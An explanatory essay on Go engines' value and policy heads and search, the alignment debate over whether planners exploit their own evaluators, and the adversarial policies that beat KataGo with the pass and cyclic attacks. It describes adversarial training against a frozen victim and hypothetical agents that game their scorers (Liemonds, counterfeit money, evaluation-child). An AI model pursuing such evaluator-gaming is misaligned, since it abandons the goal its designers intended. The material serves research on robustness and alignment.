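# Whether outside attacks on Go engines show that agents exploit their own evaluators

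## How a Go engine judges positions and chooses moves

Go is a board game for two players, and the best Go programs have been stronger than any human since 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available engine. The program loses to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering it into positions that KataGo misjudges. Whether this shows that KataGo, or any other system trained to plan ahead, exploits its own misjudgements depends on how an engine scores positions and uses those scores to choose moves.

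### The rules

Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays where it was placed unless the opponent captures it. Stones of one colour that sit next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points touching the group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and all its stones come off the board together. Even a group of sixty stones can be captured in one move if it has only one liberty left.

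A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even with best play. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, which players call eyes. The opponent cannot fill either eye while the other is open, because a stone played there would have no liberties and capture nothing. A dead group is still on the board, but its owner cannot save it. Strong players seldom play moves to capture dead stones, because both sides already know how the fight would end.

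A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computers need a scoring rule that doesn't depend on such agreement, and Tromp and Taylor provide one in *The game of Go*. Each player gets a point for every stone of their own on the board, and a point for every empty point from which paths of empty points lead only to their own stones. White, who moves second, usually receives a fixed bonus called the komi (6.5 points in Wang and colleagues' matches). The player with the higher total wins.

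Under this rule, a dead stone that hasn't been captured still counts for its owner. The empty points around it count for neither player, because they now connect to both colours. KataGo uses a slightly more lenient version. Before counting, it removes enemy stones from any area that an algorithm can prove safe even if the area's owner always passes. In its self-play setting, KataGo also ends the game as soon as such areas cover the whole board.

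A short program can determine the winner of any finished game with certainty. But Go has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, and no machine can follow every continuation of an unfinished game to its end, so an engine has to stop searching at some point and estimate who will win.

### The network and its two heads

Chess programmers had considerable success with hand-written rules for evaluating positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the chess engine Stockfish added up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found hand-written rules that worked for Go. Go programs had to learn their evaluations instead, at first from records of human games and later from self-play, which means training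 on games that the engine plays against itself.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone. Its successor, AlphaZero, extended the method to chess and shogi. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which followed the same approach with about a fiftieth of the computation of a comparable engine.

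All three contain a neural network with two outputs. The network takes a position *s*, together with some recent history, and returns

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The policy head produces **p**, a probability for each possible next move. The value head produces *v*, an estimate of how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. On AlphaZero's scale −1 is a certain loss and +1 a certain win, so a 75 per cent chance of winning comes out as +0.5. The value head is the engine's evaluator, the part of an agent that scores positions, outcomes or plans.

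An engine could play the move its policy head rates highest, without searching ahead. Silver and colleagues tried this with AlphaGo Zero and measured the result on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Without search, the network reached 3,055, a little below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185, so search accounted for most of the difference between a good player and a superhuman one.

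### One move, step by step

The engine looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. The current position is the root of a tree, each legal move leads to a child, and each reply leads to a child of that child. Each simulation starts at the root, follows a single branch and adds one new position at its end. The number of simulations per move, or visits, measures how much the engine searches. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 in training and AlphaZero used 800. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo with amounts of search ranging from none, where the policy head alone picks the move, to ten million visits.

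On the way down, the search has to choose a branch at every position. Wu gives KataGo's rule, which goes by the name PUCT. The walk moves to the child *c* with the largest value of

$$V_c + k\,P_c\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1 + N_c}$$

*V*<sub>c</sub> is the average of the value estimates collected so far at *c* and in the positions below it. *P*<sub>c</sub> is the probability that the policy head gave to the move leading to *c*. *N*<sub>c</sub> is the number of simulations that have gone through *c*, and *N*<sub>all</sub> is the total for *c* and all its siblings. The constant *k*, which Wu set to 1.1, determines how much weight the second part of the sum, the exploration term, has relative to *V*<sub>c</sub>.

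Suppose a search has spent 100 simulations on three moves, with these invented numbers:

| Move | V<sub>c</sub> | P<sub>c</sub> | N<sub>c</sub> | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.081 | 0.631 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.165 | 0.665 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.110 | 0.510 |

Move A has the best average, but the next simulation goes to move B, which the policy head rates fairly high and the search has tried only 19 times. The exploration term shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the search keeps visiting a move only if its average stays high. In *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, a forum thread that prints these quantities for the engine Leela Zero, only the policy probability stays fixed as visits accumulate. A move with no visits has no average yet, so KataGo uses the parent position's average minus a penalty of up to 0.2.

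When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The policy head gives probabilities for the moves from there, and the value head gives a score. The engine does not play the game out to check that score. If the branch ends in two passes, the game is over, and the search uses the actual result under the rules instead of an estimate.

The search then uses the new score to update the average of every position back up the branch. If nine scores below a move average +0.5 and a tenth comes in at −0.5, the move's average drops to +0.4. Silver and colleagues argue that this averaging helps AlphaZero work with an imperfect network, because errors in a large subtree tend to cancel. The minimax search of older chess programs, they argue, passes the biggest error to the root because it backs up only the single best line. Errors cancel only if some are too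 high and others too low. Suppose C's one visit in the table had returned +0.90 by mistake. Its total would jump to 1.01, and the next simulation would go there. Accurate scores for the positions below C would soon bring its average down, but if the network made the same mistake throughout the branch, the search would keep visiting C.

The opponent makes every second move on a branch, but the engine has no separate model of the opponent. It uses the same policy head to propose the opponent's replies and the same value head to score them, with the sign reversed because a position worth +0.6 to one player is worth −0.6 to the other. Wang and colleagues write this as a maximum at the engine's turns and a minimum at the opponent's. If the opponent has one reply that leaves the engine at +0.6 and another that leaves it at −0.2, most simulations follow the second. With a split of 10 to 90, the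 engine's move averages −0.12, close to the −0.2 it would get against the opponent's better reply.

The search therefore models the opponent as a copy of the engine, with the same blind spots. Suppose the policy head gives a strong reply a probability of one in a thousand, and the replies already explored all score about the same. By a rough calculation from the constants in Wu's original run, the search does not try that reply until the parent position has had more than 30,000 simulations.

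After its simulations, the engine chooses a move by visit count rather than average score. In match play, AlphaZero takes the most visited move at the root, while in training it draws a move at random in proportion to the visits. Both cases are covered by a formula that makes a move's probability proportional to N<sup>1/τ</sup>, where N is its visit count and τ is a temperature setting. If three moves have 600, 190 and 10 visits, τ = 1 gives them probabilities of about 75, 24 and 1 per cent, and τ = 0.5 gives about 91, 9 and almost 0 per cent. Using visit counts offers some protection against flukes, because a move whose high average comes from a single visit must keep that average up through many more visits before the engine will play it.

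### Where the two heads get their numbers

AlphaGo Zero's network began with random parameters and therefore with random play. For each position in a self-play game, the program stored the position *s*, the search's distribution over moves **π** (the visit counts turned into probabilities) and the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusted θ to reduce

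$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the value head for errors in predicting the result. If the head gave +0.4 and the player lost, the penalty is (−1 − 0.4)<sup>2</sup>, or 1.96. The middle term is smallest when **p** equals **π**, so it trains the policy head to imitate the search. The last term keeps the parameters small, to stop the network from fitting its training games too closely.

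The policy head thus learns to propose, without searching, the moves that the search found by looking ahead. This makes the next round of search stronger, which in turn gives the policy head a better target. The value head trains directly on the real result, *z*, but the policy head trains on the choices of a search that relies on the value head, so its link to the result is less direct.

KataGo keeps this scheme but changes some details. During self-play, it mixes random noise into the policy probabilities at the root so that it tries unexpected moves. It then removes most of the visits that came purely from exploration before training the policy head on the visit counts. In Wu's main run, only about a quarter of the turns got a full search, with 600 simulations at first and 1,000 later. The rest got a quicker search, so the same amount of computation produced more finished games and therefore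 more results for training the value head.

Each game gives the network only one win or loss to learn from. If a player lost by misjudging one corner, the result doesn't show which part of the board was responsible. Wu therefore added outputs that predict the final score and which player will own each point, so that training corrects the network's assessment of the corner where the mistake was made. His main run used 4.2 million games and about 241 million training samples, with no human games.

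### Winning and the estimate of winning

The value head estimates who will win under the rules of Go, and its estimate can be wrong. An overrated position is one whose estimated value for a player is well above its true value, meaning the result with best play on both sides. Nobody can compute the true value of most positions on a full-size board, but a person can sometimes work it out for a particular position by reading a capture through to the end.

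The training target *z* also only approximates the true value, because it is the result of a game between two copies of the same engine. If neither copy ever finds the way to capture a certain shape, the shape survives, its owner wins, and the result confirms the mistaken score.

The search uses the actual result only when it reaches the end of a game. In all other positions, it compares estimates of the result. The program can be described as trying to win with the help of an estimate or as trying to make the estimate high, and in most positions both descriptions predict the same move. Alignment writers disagree about which description fits trained planners in general. The phrase "exploiting an evaluator" does not help resolve this disagreement, because it can refer to quite different events.

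In an outside attack, a separate opponent leads the engine into positions it misjudges. In the cyclic attack on KataGo, for example, the opponent lures the engine into building a ring of stones that the value head scores as safe, and then captures the ring.

Error selection does not require such an opponent. Whatever the chooser's aim, the highest-scored of many options tends to have a score that is too high, because overestimating an option helps put it at the top. For example, a Go engine that is trying to win might have two hundred possible moves and play the only one whose resulting position it scores at +0.9, even though that position is lost.

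In the alignment literature, grader-optimization means that an agent's main or only aim is a high output from an evaluator, not the thing the evaluator's designers wanted to measure. An engine whose only fault is error selection would drop its losing move if someone proved to it that the move loses. A grader-optimizing engine would choose a lost position that its value head scores at +0.99 over a won one scored at +0.8, even after seeing proof that the first position is lost.

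## The claim that planners search against their own evaluators

*Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* is a thread on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI alignment takes place. A safety property is adversarially robust if it holds even for inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail. The questioner understood why ChatGPT needed this, since some of its hundred million users were deliberately trying to break it. But many alignment researchers want the same robustness in future systems that nobody outside is attacking. The questioner saw no "malicious ghost" in such a system and asked where the attack would come from.

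According to one reply, the attacker is inside the agent, in the part that makes plans. In the design it describes, a value network estimates how good a state of the world is, an action network proposes actions likely to be good, and a world model predicts what happens after each action. Monte Carlo tree search uses all three, and the agent takes the action that leads to the outcome with the best score.

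Suppose the value network gives its highest scores to a few strange states that its designers would call bad. The search looks for the highest-scoring states, so it is looking for the network's errors, although no part of the agent represents them as errors.

This is very nearly the design of a Go engine. The value head does the job of the value network, and the policy head does the job of the action network. The engine doesn't have to learn a world model, because the rules of Go determine exactly what the board will look like after each move.

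The answerer exempted language models and Gato, a DeepMind system that the answer describes as trained only to predict human actions, because neither had a planner and so any hostile inputs would come from other people. But every serious design the answerer could think of for an agent trained by reward would search for inputs that fool its own value function, and the answerer invited readers to propose an exception.

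Words like "attack" and "adversary" suggest malice, which the argument doesn't need. Another participant in the thread compares the planner to players in a tabletop role-playing game whose game master has planned epic battles. The players discover that under the house rules bread, garlic and a cheap healing potion make an enormous explosion, and they use it to blow up every enemy, including the final boss. They have nothing against the game master and are just trying hard to win under rules whose writer didn't foresee this. In another participant's example, Soviet factories gamed their production targets because that was the simplest way to meet them, not because they hated the government.

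Another comment in the thread distinguishes two meanings of robustness for a score X that is supposed to measure Y. The stronger requirement is that X should keep tracking Y even when someone is trying to get a high X and a low Y. The commenter suggests it is often enough that very strong selection for X still produces a proportionate amount of Y when nobody is trying to lower Y. But the two requirements may be equivalent if X and Y depend on the same limited resource, because whatever the agent uses on an easy way to raise X is no longer available for Y.

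### Diamonds and Liemonds

The answerer's main example includes this kind of competition. Engineers who want an AI to make diamonds train a value function that gives diamonds high scores. But it gives equally high scores to "Liemonds", fake diamonds that take far fewer resources to make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's resources could make 100 diamonds or 10,000 Liemonds, and that each object scores one point. Making only diamonds scores 100, splitting the resources evenly scores 5,050, and making only Liemonds scores 10,000, so an agent that chooses the plan with the highest score will make no diamonds.

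To test whether self-reflection would help, the answerer imagines an agent that can consider its own weaknesses and choose what to think about next. It could simulate other superintelligences, research diamonds or research Liemonds. It rules out the simulations because a simulated superintelligence might manipulate it. It then chooses to research Liemonds because they take fewer resources to produce. The agent's caution only protects it from dangers it can recognise, and it doesn't recognise Liemonds as a danger because by its own standards a Liemond is as good as a diamond.

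The answerer distinguishes this from self-deception. Suppose an agent wants a million dollars. It could tamper with its own mind so that it believed it had the money. But while it is still planning, its world model predicts a future in which the agent is deluded and has no money, and its value function gives that future a low score. The agent could also print counterfeit notes. If training left it with a value function that doesn't distinguish counterfeit notes from real ones, it correctly predicts a future full of counterfeits and gives that future a high score. The claim about planners is about errors like the one in the counterfeiting case, where the prediction is right but the score is wrong, at least from the designers' point of view.

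People may do something similar. The answerer describes someone who cares about saving lives and decides to help people freeze their heads, so that a computer can one day run their minds in a pleasant simulation. This person's feelings about saving lives all come from experience with living human bodies, yet they still think of uploading and consider it an excellent way to save lives. The answerer sees no reason why an AI of similar intelligence wouldn't have the equivalent thought about Liemonds.

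### What the planning is aimed at

In reply, a critic grants nearly all of the set-up, including that the value function has holes, that the agent is at least as intelligent as a person, and that it would readily accept a Liemond if somebody handed it one. But the critic denies that the agent's planning would seek out the holes. The agent could direct its effort that way, the critic argues, but it could also go in many other directions, and the answerer has given no reason to expect this one.

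According to the critic, the value function estimates how well things are going and helps shape the agent's habits during training, but it is not the agent's goal. The agent got rewards for obtaining diamonds in training, so it acquired habits of thought that lead to diamonds. When it plans, it gives its planner a goal such as "find out how diamonds form" or "get diamonds from a jeweller". The planner may be extremely capable, but it works on the goal it receives. The answers it gets from books, experiments and jewellers are mostly about diamonds.

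An agent that fails at making diamonds will produce junk, but it won't produce Liemonds by accident. It would have to make them deliberately, and it would have a reason to do that only if it had asked how to get the highest possible diamond *score*. The critic compares this to the difference between trying to make a million dollars and trying to convince yourself that you have. A person could plan to convince themselves, but that wouldn't help someone who wants the money.

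The answerer thinks this works only for an agent that doesn't think very hard. A capable agent doesn't take the first plan that comes to mind. It generates several and compares them, and if it can think of opening a printing shop to earn money, it isn't far from thinking of printing the money. The critic answers that the agent can think of such a plan perfectly well, but has no particular motive to go looking for it or to carry it out. (They also disagree about whether training would wear away an agent's habit of trying such tricks, or only correct the value function each time a trick worked.)

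Part of this disagreement is about numbers. The critic offers an analogy with a face classifier, a program that scores how much an image looks like a face. If you search all possible images for the highest score, you will probably get a meaningless pattern that fools the classifier. But if you take 10,000 images from a generator trained to produce natural-looking pictures and keep the five with the highest scores, the critic bets that all five will be faces. The generator hardly ever produces the patterns that fool the classifier.

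The answerer accepts the prediction but points out that 10,000 is a small number. If the generator produces a fooling image once in a million tries, a batch of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of containing one, while a batch of a billion would contain about a thousand. The planner's chance of finding the holes therefore depends on how often its generator proposes them and how many proposals it examines. In a Go engine, the policy head is the generator, and the number of visits limits how many proposals the search examines.

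### Where the two sides agree

The two do find designs that they would describe in the same way. One is an agent that the answerer calls ThermodynamicBot. It considers complete histories *h* of the world, including its own action, and draws one at random with probability

$$P(h) = \frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'} e^{U(h')/T}}$$

where *U*(*h*) is the score the agent gives to that history and *T* is a small positive number. It then takes the action that appears in the history it has drawn. The smaller *T* is, the more strongly the draw favours high scores. At *T* = 1, a history that scores five points more than another is about 150 times as likely, and at *T* = 0.5 it is about 22,000 times as likely. The critic agrees that this agent would need a score function with no exploitable errors. But in the critic's view nobody could build a competent agent this way, because it would waste most of its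 effort on plans it should never have considered. The answerer thinks some world models would make the calculation cheap.

The answerer and the critic agreed on the case that matters for Go. The answerer described an agent with a value function and a world model that uses Monte Carlo tree search and picks the action with the highest expected score, and asked whether it is optimising its value function. The critic accepted that description, adding only that the design would also need a policy to propose actions.

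A Go engine has such a policy, and it is a good place to look for evidence because it has features the diamond-making agent lacks. The rules settle who has won, so nobody can dispute whether the evaluator was wrong, as they might about the value of an uploaded mind. Anyone can increase the number of visits and see what happens to the engine's choices. The critic expects a more sophisticated agent to decide what question to put to its planner, but a Go engine cannot do this. KataGo's search compares moves by their average value, whatever the position.

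Such a test could weaken the answerer's claim more than the critic's argument, though. Both sides describe KataGo as optimising its evaluator, so the answerer's claim would be in serious doubt if even KataGo didn't steer towards positions it misjudges. The opposite result would barely affect the critic's argument, which has always been about agents that choose their own thoughts, which KataGo doesn't do.

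Go also differs from the diamond example in how much a mistaken score can add. The answerer stipulates that Liemonds can bring a score many times higher than any number of diamonds could, whereas a value head on AlphaZero's scale cannot go above +1. A mistaken score can therefore beat a sound move at +0.95 by at most 0.05, but if the engine's best sound move is at −0.6, a position wrongly scored at +0.9 beats it by 1.5. So if a Go engine's search favors its evaluator's errors, the effect should be strongest when the engine is losing.

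### Evaluation-child and value-child

Alex Turner, who coined the term "grader-optimization", agrees with the answerer that a determined search for high scores will find the scorer's mistakes. He concludes that people shouldn't build agents that aim for high scores. He and Garrett Baker argued for this in 2022 with a story about a mother whose son is getting into trouble at school.

The mother can make her son care about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well, or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy evaluation-child and the second value-child. Evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to rate each plan for hard work and for good behaviour, then picks the plan with the highest total.

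At first the two boys behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her opinion of any plan that involves spending time near him. As evaluation-child gets cleverer, his model of her starts to include this, so he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. Later he studies the model itself and finds that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, it returns ten million, whereas an excellent plan used to score eight or nine. This gives him a strong reason to carry out the plan, but value-child has no reason to because it involves no hard work.

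Turner makes the same complaint about any agent that scores every possible plan and takes the top one (argmax). Such an agent is fully exposed to error selection, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. He doesn't think simple goals protect against this. He expects a superintelligent planner searching a large space of real-world plans to exploit a grader for petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe as surely as a grader for human values.

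In December 2022 Turner added a note to clarify that he was not arguing against ever choosing the option you rate highest. His term "grader-optimizer" doesn't cover an agent that merely uses a grader along the way. His example is a man who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun. The man is using his sense of fun to choose, and there is nothing wrong with that. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate the most fun.

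Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, has questioned whether the two designs really differ. To pick a plan, value-child has to judge whether it involves hard work, and his judgement can be wrong too. If he goes by the number of hours at his desk, a plan to spend fourteen hours there, half asleep for most of them, will look excellent to him. He will choose it even though he has no interest in evaluations, and the more plans he considers, the more likely he is to find one like it.

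In a footnote to the story, Turner answers by distinguishing between trying to find a plan that you would evaluate as good and finding plans that evaluate as good. Value-child does the second. The two boys' choices can be identical until they learn of a mistake, so the difference appears only then, as it does with an engine shown proof that its move loses. Value-child will change his plan when he hears that he slept through the afternoon, while evaluation-child will go on drawing scribbles that he knows his mother would be wrong to approve of.

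A Go engine can detect a mistake only by searching further, until better estimates or a finished game lower the move's average score. It then drops the move. Value-child would drop it because it loses, and evaluation-child because its score has fallen, so the engine's behaviour fits both descriptions.

Turner's argument also depends on how open-ended the domain is. One commenter objected that he was confusing a grader in the outside world, which an agent might manipulate by acting on it, with a grader inside the agent that only ranks plans. The commenter saw no connection between the risk of manipulating the second kind and how open-ended the domain is. Turner replied that his argument had been about the second kind, and that open-ended domains are still harder to grade because more can happen in them. He thought it far harder to find a manipulative state in the video game Dota 2 than in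 the real world. KataGo has an internal grader and only plays Go, so on Turner's view its planner should have less to exploit than one that acts in the real world.

### Whether an agent can avoid fooling itself

Turner defends three theses as an alternative to robust grading. The first is that an influence on an agent's decisions can be unreliable in some situations and still work. Somebody who loves diamonds might buy a fake from a reputable jeweller and still acquire many real ones. A participant in the LessWrong thread similarly argues that many inputs break ChatGPT, but that it does nothing to bring them about, so users who aren't trying to break it seldom run into them.

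Turner's second thesis is that values guide the search and are not the quantity it is meant to increase. This generalizes the critic's reply about diamonds. The third is that an agent that can reason about its own thinking will try to avoid inputs that would fool its values, because being fooled would get it less of what it values.

A commenter on Turner's work turned the third thesis into a short argument. Suppose an agent's evaluator takes its own imperfection into account, and the agent uses it to evaluate a plan to score a vast number of plans with this same evaluator and carry out the winner. The evaluator can predict that some bad plans must score very highly by mistake, and that one of them would probably win. It therefore gives the whole procedure a low score, and the agent looks for a better way to plan. A simple argmax agent doesn't do this, because it evaluates the consequences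 of carrying out each plan but not of choosing its plans in this way.

The argument supports Turner, but in it an agent also avoids its evaluator's errors by following that evaluator. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made a related objection to Turner, that the case against graders applies to simple, static ones. The mother in the story is a fixed function from plans to numbers. A grader that keeps learning, and that also judges ways of thinking, might be much harder to exploit. If so, the problem is the kind of grader, not the fact that an agent follows one.

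KataGo's value head is static in this sense. Its parameters don't change during a match, and it scores only board positions, so it can't give a low score to the plan of searching ten million positions and trusting the result. KataGo therefore lacks any protection that reflection might give a more sophisticated agent.

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, doubted that reflection gives that much protection even to people. People don't score every possible plan, and they can reflect, yet they regularly join cults and invent crazy ideologies. Turner answered that in most of these cases other people were doing the optimising by shaping ideas to win converts. Dai thought that many such ideas came from people who were honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. In his view, dangerous thoughts are common enough that even a limited search will find them.

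The Go attacks raise the same question about the engine that this raises about humans, which is whether it takes an outsider to cause the error. Turner conceded in part, saying he now thought dangerous thoughts were more common than he had believed, but he didn't think this affected his original point about agents that aim at high evaluations.

Turner had said that he usually considers at most three plans in a planning session, and that most of the work goes into the habits that bring those plans to mind. Dai also objected that an AI as capable as a whole human society might have to search as much as that society does. It would then encounter as many dangerous thoughts, or more if they are more common in unfamiliar territory. I find this the most convincing objection because it assumes nothing about what the agent wants.

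Turner had already acknowledged, in the essay with the story of the two boys, that the curse varies in severity. If he is grumpy while considering one of three research directions, he may wrongly reject the best one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal.

### What each side expects from an engine left alone

Suppose KataGo plays a strong opponent that tries to win by normal means and knows nothing about KataGo's weaknesses. Both sides of this debate can expect error selection to make KataGo choose some moves with inflated scores, so finding a few such moves doesn't favour either side. They disagree about how often KataGo heads for the positions it misjudges most.

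If the answerer is right, the search favors positions that KataGo overrates. KataGo should then build the shapes it misjudges, such as the ring-shaped groups of the cyclic attack, more often than an equally strong engine that judges them correctly. More visits should at first make this more frequent, since a larger search can find more distant errors. The trend should reverse only when the search is deep enough to reach the capture. The effect should also be larger in games that KataGo is losing, because few other positions will score as high as one mistakenly rated +0.9.

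If the critic's account applies to Go, the engine should enter these positions about as often as ordinary strong play does. The policy head proposes moves like those that worked well in training, and training did not single out the misjudged shapes as targets. Extra search visits should mostly go to sound continuations, and the engine should seldom lose because of a large blind spot unless an opponent leads it there. The critic is less committed to this prediction than the answerer is to the opposite one, because the critic has agreed that tree search optimises its value function.

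Neither side discusses the opponent's role in Go. Nobody resists an agent that sets out to make Liemonds, but in Go the opponent plays every second move, and KataGo's search models the opponent as a copy of KataGo. If KataGo overrates a position for itself, the modeled opponent will avoid that position whenever an alternative looks better to it, so the search's predicted line of play will include the position only when the search finds a way to force it. For this reason alone, KataGo might seldom reach its own blind spots, even if a planner with no opponent would go straight to them.

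Someone could test the two predictions against each other by counting how often the engine builds the misjudged shapes in ordinary games at different numbers of visits. Games against an adversary trained to produce those shapes would not be enough on their own, because both predictions imply that the engine will lose such games.

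## How outside attackers beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues' program can only place stones or pass, like any player, and has to win under the rules. Its advantage is that it can practise indefinitely against an engine that doesn't learn from its defeats.

### Practising against a frozen engine

In self-play, both players share a network and improve together, so a trick that wins games tends to stop working. Wang and colleagues instead trained one program, the adversary, against a fully trained copy of KataGo with frozen parameters, the victim. They call this victim-play. The adversary learns only from positions where it was its turn to move, because learning from the victim's moves would teach it to play like KataGo.

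The adversary has its own policy and value heads, which learn in the same way as KataGo's but from games against this victim. The training procedure rewards the adversary for winning, not for raising KataGo's estimate of its own chances. Wang and colleagues also recorded the margin in points, but they didn't train the adversary to increase it. Overconfidence in KataGo helps the adversary because KataGo then leaves weak groups undefended, but the adversary gets no reward if KataGo overrates a position and still wins.

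The adversary can run the victim's network on any position and read the output, but it can't access the network's parameters. Anyone with a copy of an engine on their own computer can do at least this. Without access to KataGo's parameters, the adversary had to start training from random ones. Wang and colleagues also saw this as an advantage, because a program trained from scratch is more likely to find odd weaknesses than to become a slightly better KataGo. The adversary's network is small, with 6 blocks of layers to the victim's 40, and needs about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

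The adversary also looks ahead differently from KataGo. KataGo's search models the opponent as a copy of itself, which would be a mistake for the adversary because it and its victim are so unlike each other. The adversary's search chooses branches at its own turns with much the same formula as KataGo's, but at the victim's turns it samples a reply from the victim's policy head.

Suppose the adversary is considering a trap that wins unless the victim finds the single correct reply, and the victim's policy head gives that reply a probability of 10 per cent. An ordinary search that discovered the reply would send most of its simulations there, and the trap's average score would fall towards −1. The adversary's search follows the correct reply only about a tenth of the time, so the average stays near

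$$0.9 \times (+1) + 0.1 \times (-1) = +0.8$$

and the adversary sets the trap, even though a competent opponent would refute it.

Wang and colleagues call this search A-MCTS-S, for adversarial Monte Carlo tree search with sampling. The only part of the victim's network it uses is the policy head. It averages scores from the adversary's own value head or from finished games, so it doesn't use KataGo's evaluations.

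A-MCTS-S underestimates a victim that searches, because it models the victim as playing directly from its policy head. The A-MCTS-S++ variant also averages the policy head's output over rotated and reflected copies of the board, as KataGo does. Modelling the victim can then take eight times as much computation, and the variant did no better in tests. Another variant, A-MCTS-R, runs a complete simulated search at each of the victim's turns, so an adversary with 600 visits would need roughly 2.5 million extra visits per move against a victim with 4,096 visits.

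The version that used less compute was usually good enough, but better predictions can help. In 50 games against a victim with a million visits per move, the adversary lost nine, five of them from winning positions. When Wang and colleagues replayed those five positions with A-MCTS-R, the adversary found a winning move in all of them. Simulating the victim with 10 visits was enough in two positions, while the hardest one took 100,000.

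A network with random parameters loses almost every game against a strong engine, so at first it has hardly any wins to learn from. It can still learn something from its defeats because, like KataGo, it also predicts the final score and the ownership of each point. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum of published KataGo checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages of training. The adversary started against an old checkpoint and moved on to a stronger one when it won more than half its games. The longer of the two curricula went through eleven checkpoints without search. It then stayed with the last one and increased that checkpoint's search in steps from 2 to 131,072 visits per move, and the adversary had to win 75 per cent of its games to advance.

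### Winning by passing

The first successful adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days to train on one V100 graphics processor. This was 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train the victim, the strongest KataGo network at the time. Without search, that network plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe. The adversary beat it in 1,047 of 1,048 games.

*Pass attack*, a page from FAR AI, the research organisation where several members of the team worked, describes the strategy. The adversary takes one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, and scatters weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them but passes before doing so. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary scores its whole corner, while KataGo gets nothing for the empty points around the scattered stones.

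In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, by about 86 points on average. It won the three games in which it didn't pass. The trained adversary won with either colour, which cruder programs could not do. One that played random moves in the outermost free ring of the board won 45 per cent of its games as White, mostly because of the komi, and almost none as Black.

Many Go players objected that KataGo hadn't really lost. Two humans would have agreed that the adversary's scattered stones were dead, removed them and given KataGo an overwhelming win. On this view, KataGo stopped playing when a sensible player would, and the adversary won on a technicality of computer scoring. Some readers counted the result in KataGo's favour, because it had behaved as its human users would want.

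Wang and colleagues call this explanation tempting but incorrect. KataGo trained under several sets of rules, and its network's input includes the current rules. The set used in these matches was at least as common in training as any other. KataGo has options that make it behave more like a human, including one that encourages it to pass when the game is nearly over, but the team turned them off. KataGo's lenient scoring didn't prevent the loss either, because KataGo passed before making its area provably safe.

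This reply is further supported by the fact that, under the same rules, the attack stopped working when KataGo searched with 32 visits per move. If KataGo had been playing to win by human scoring, looking a little further ahead would have given it no reason to play on. The objectors are right, though, that the pass attack reveals little about how well KataGo judges fights between groups of stones. The attack gets KataGo to end the game too early, in a situation that human players would resolve by agreement.

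### The ring

Wang and colleagues wanted the next adversary to find a different attack, so they patched the victim to stop it from passing while it had a legal move outside territory that was provably its own. The patched engine was about as strong as before, and the pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

One adversary exploited a weakness in the patch. It started from the parameters of an early KataGo checkpoint and learned to set up a seki, a standoff in which whichever player moves first loses stones. Both players should leave a seki alone and pass when nothing else remains. The patched engine couldn't pass, so it played into the standoff and lost. Unpatched KataGo beat this adversary. An outside attack can therefore succeed without an error in the evaluator if something else prevents the engine from making the right move.

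The adversary that started from random parameters learned the cyclic attack. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14 per cent of the victim's training computation. It played less than 2 per cent as many games as KataGo had in training, but games against a victim that searches deeply take a lot of computation. It won all 1,048 games against the patched engine without search, and 97.3 per cent of games against unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

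An expert on the team analysed one of these games move by move. KataGo played Black, with the patch and 1,600 visits per move. The adversary played White and made poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 90 per cent. A strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20, the adversary began building a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere the adversary played close to the edges and let KataGo take control of the centre. The expert suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can ignore many of the adversary's moves there.

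From move 74, the adversary, playing White, used its apparently dead stones as the core of a trap. Over more than a hundred moves, it led KataGo to surround them with a closed ring of black stones, while White closed in on the ring from outside. Until the adversary played move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the saving moves, but KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring could not escape. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not make up for the loss of so many stones.

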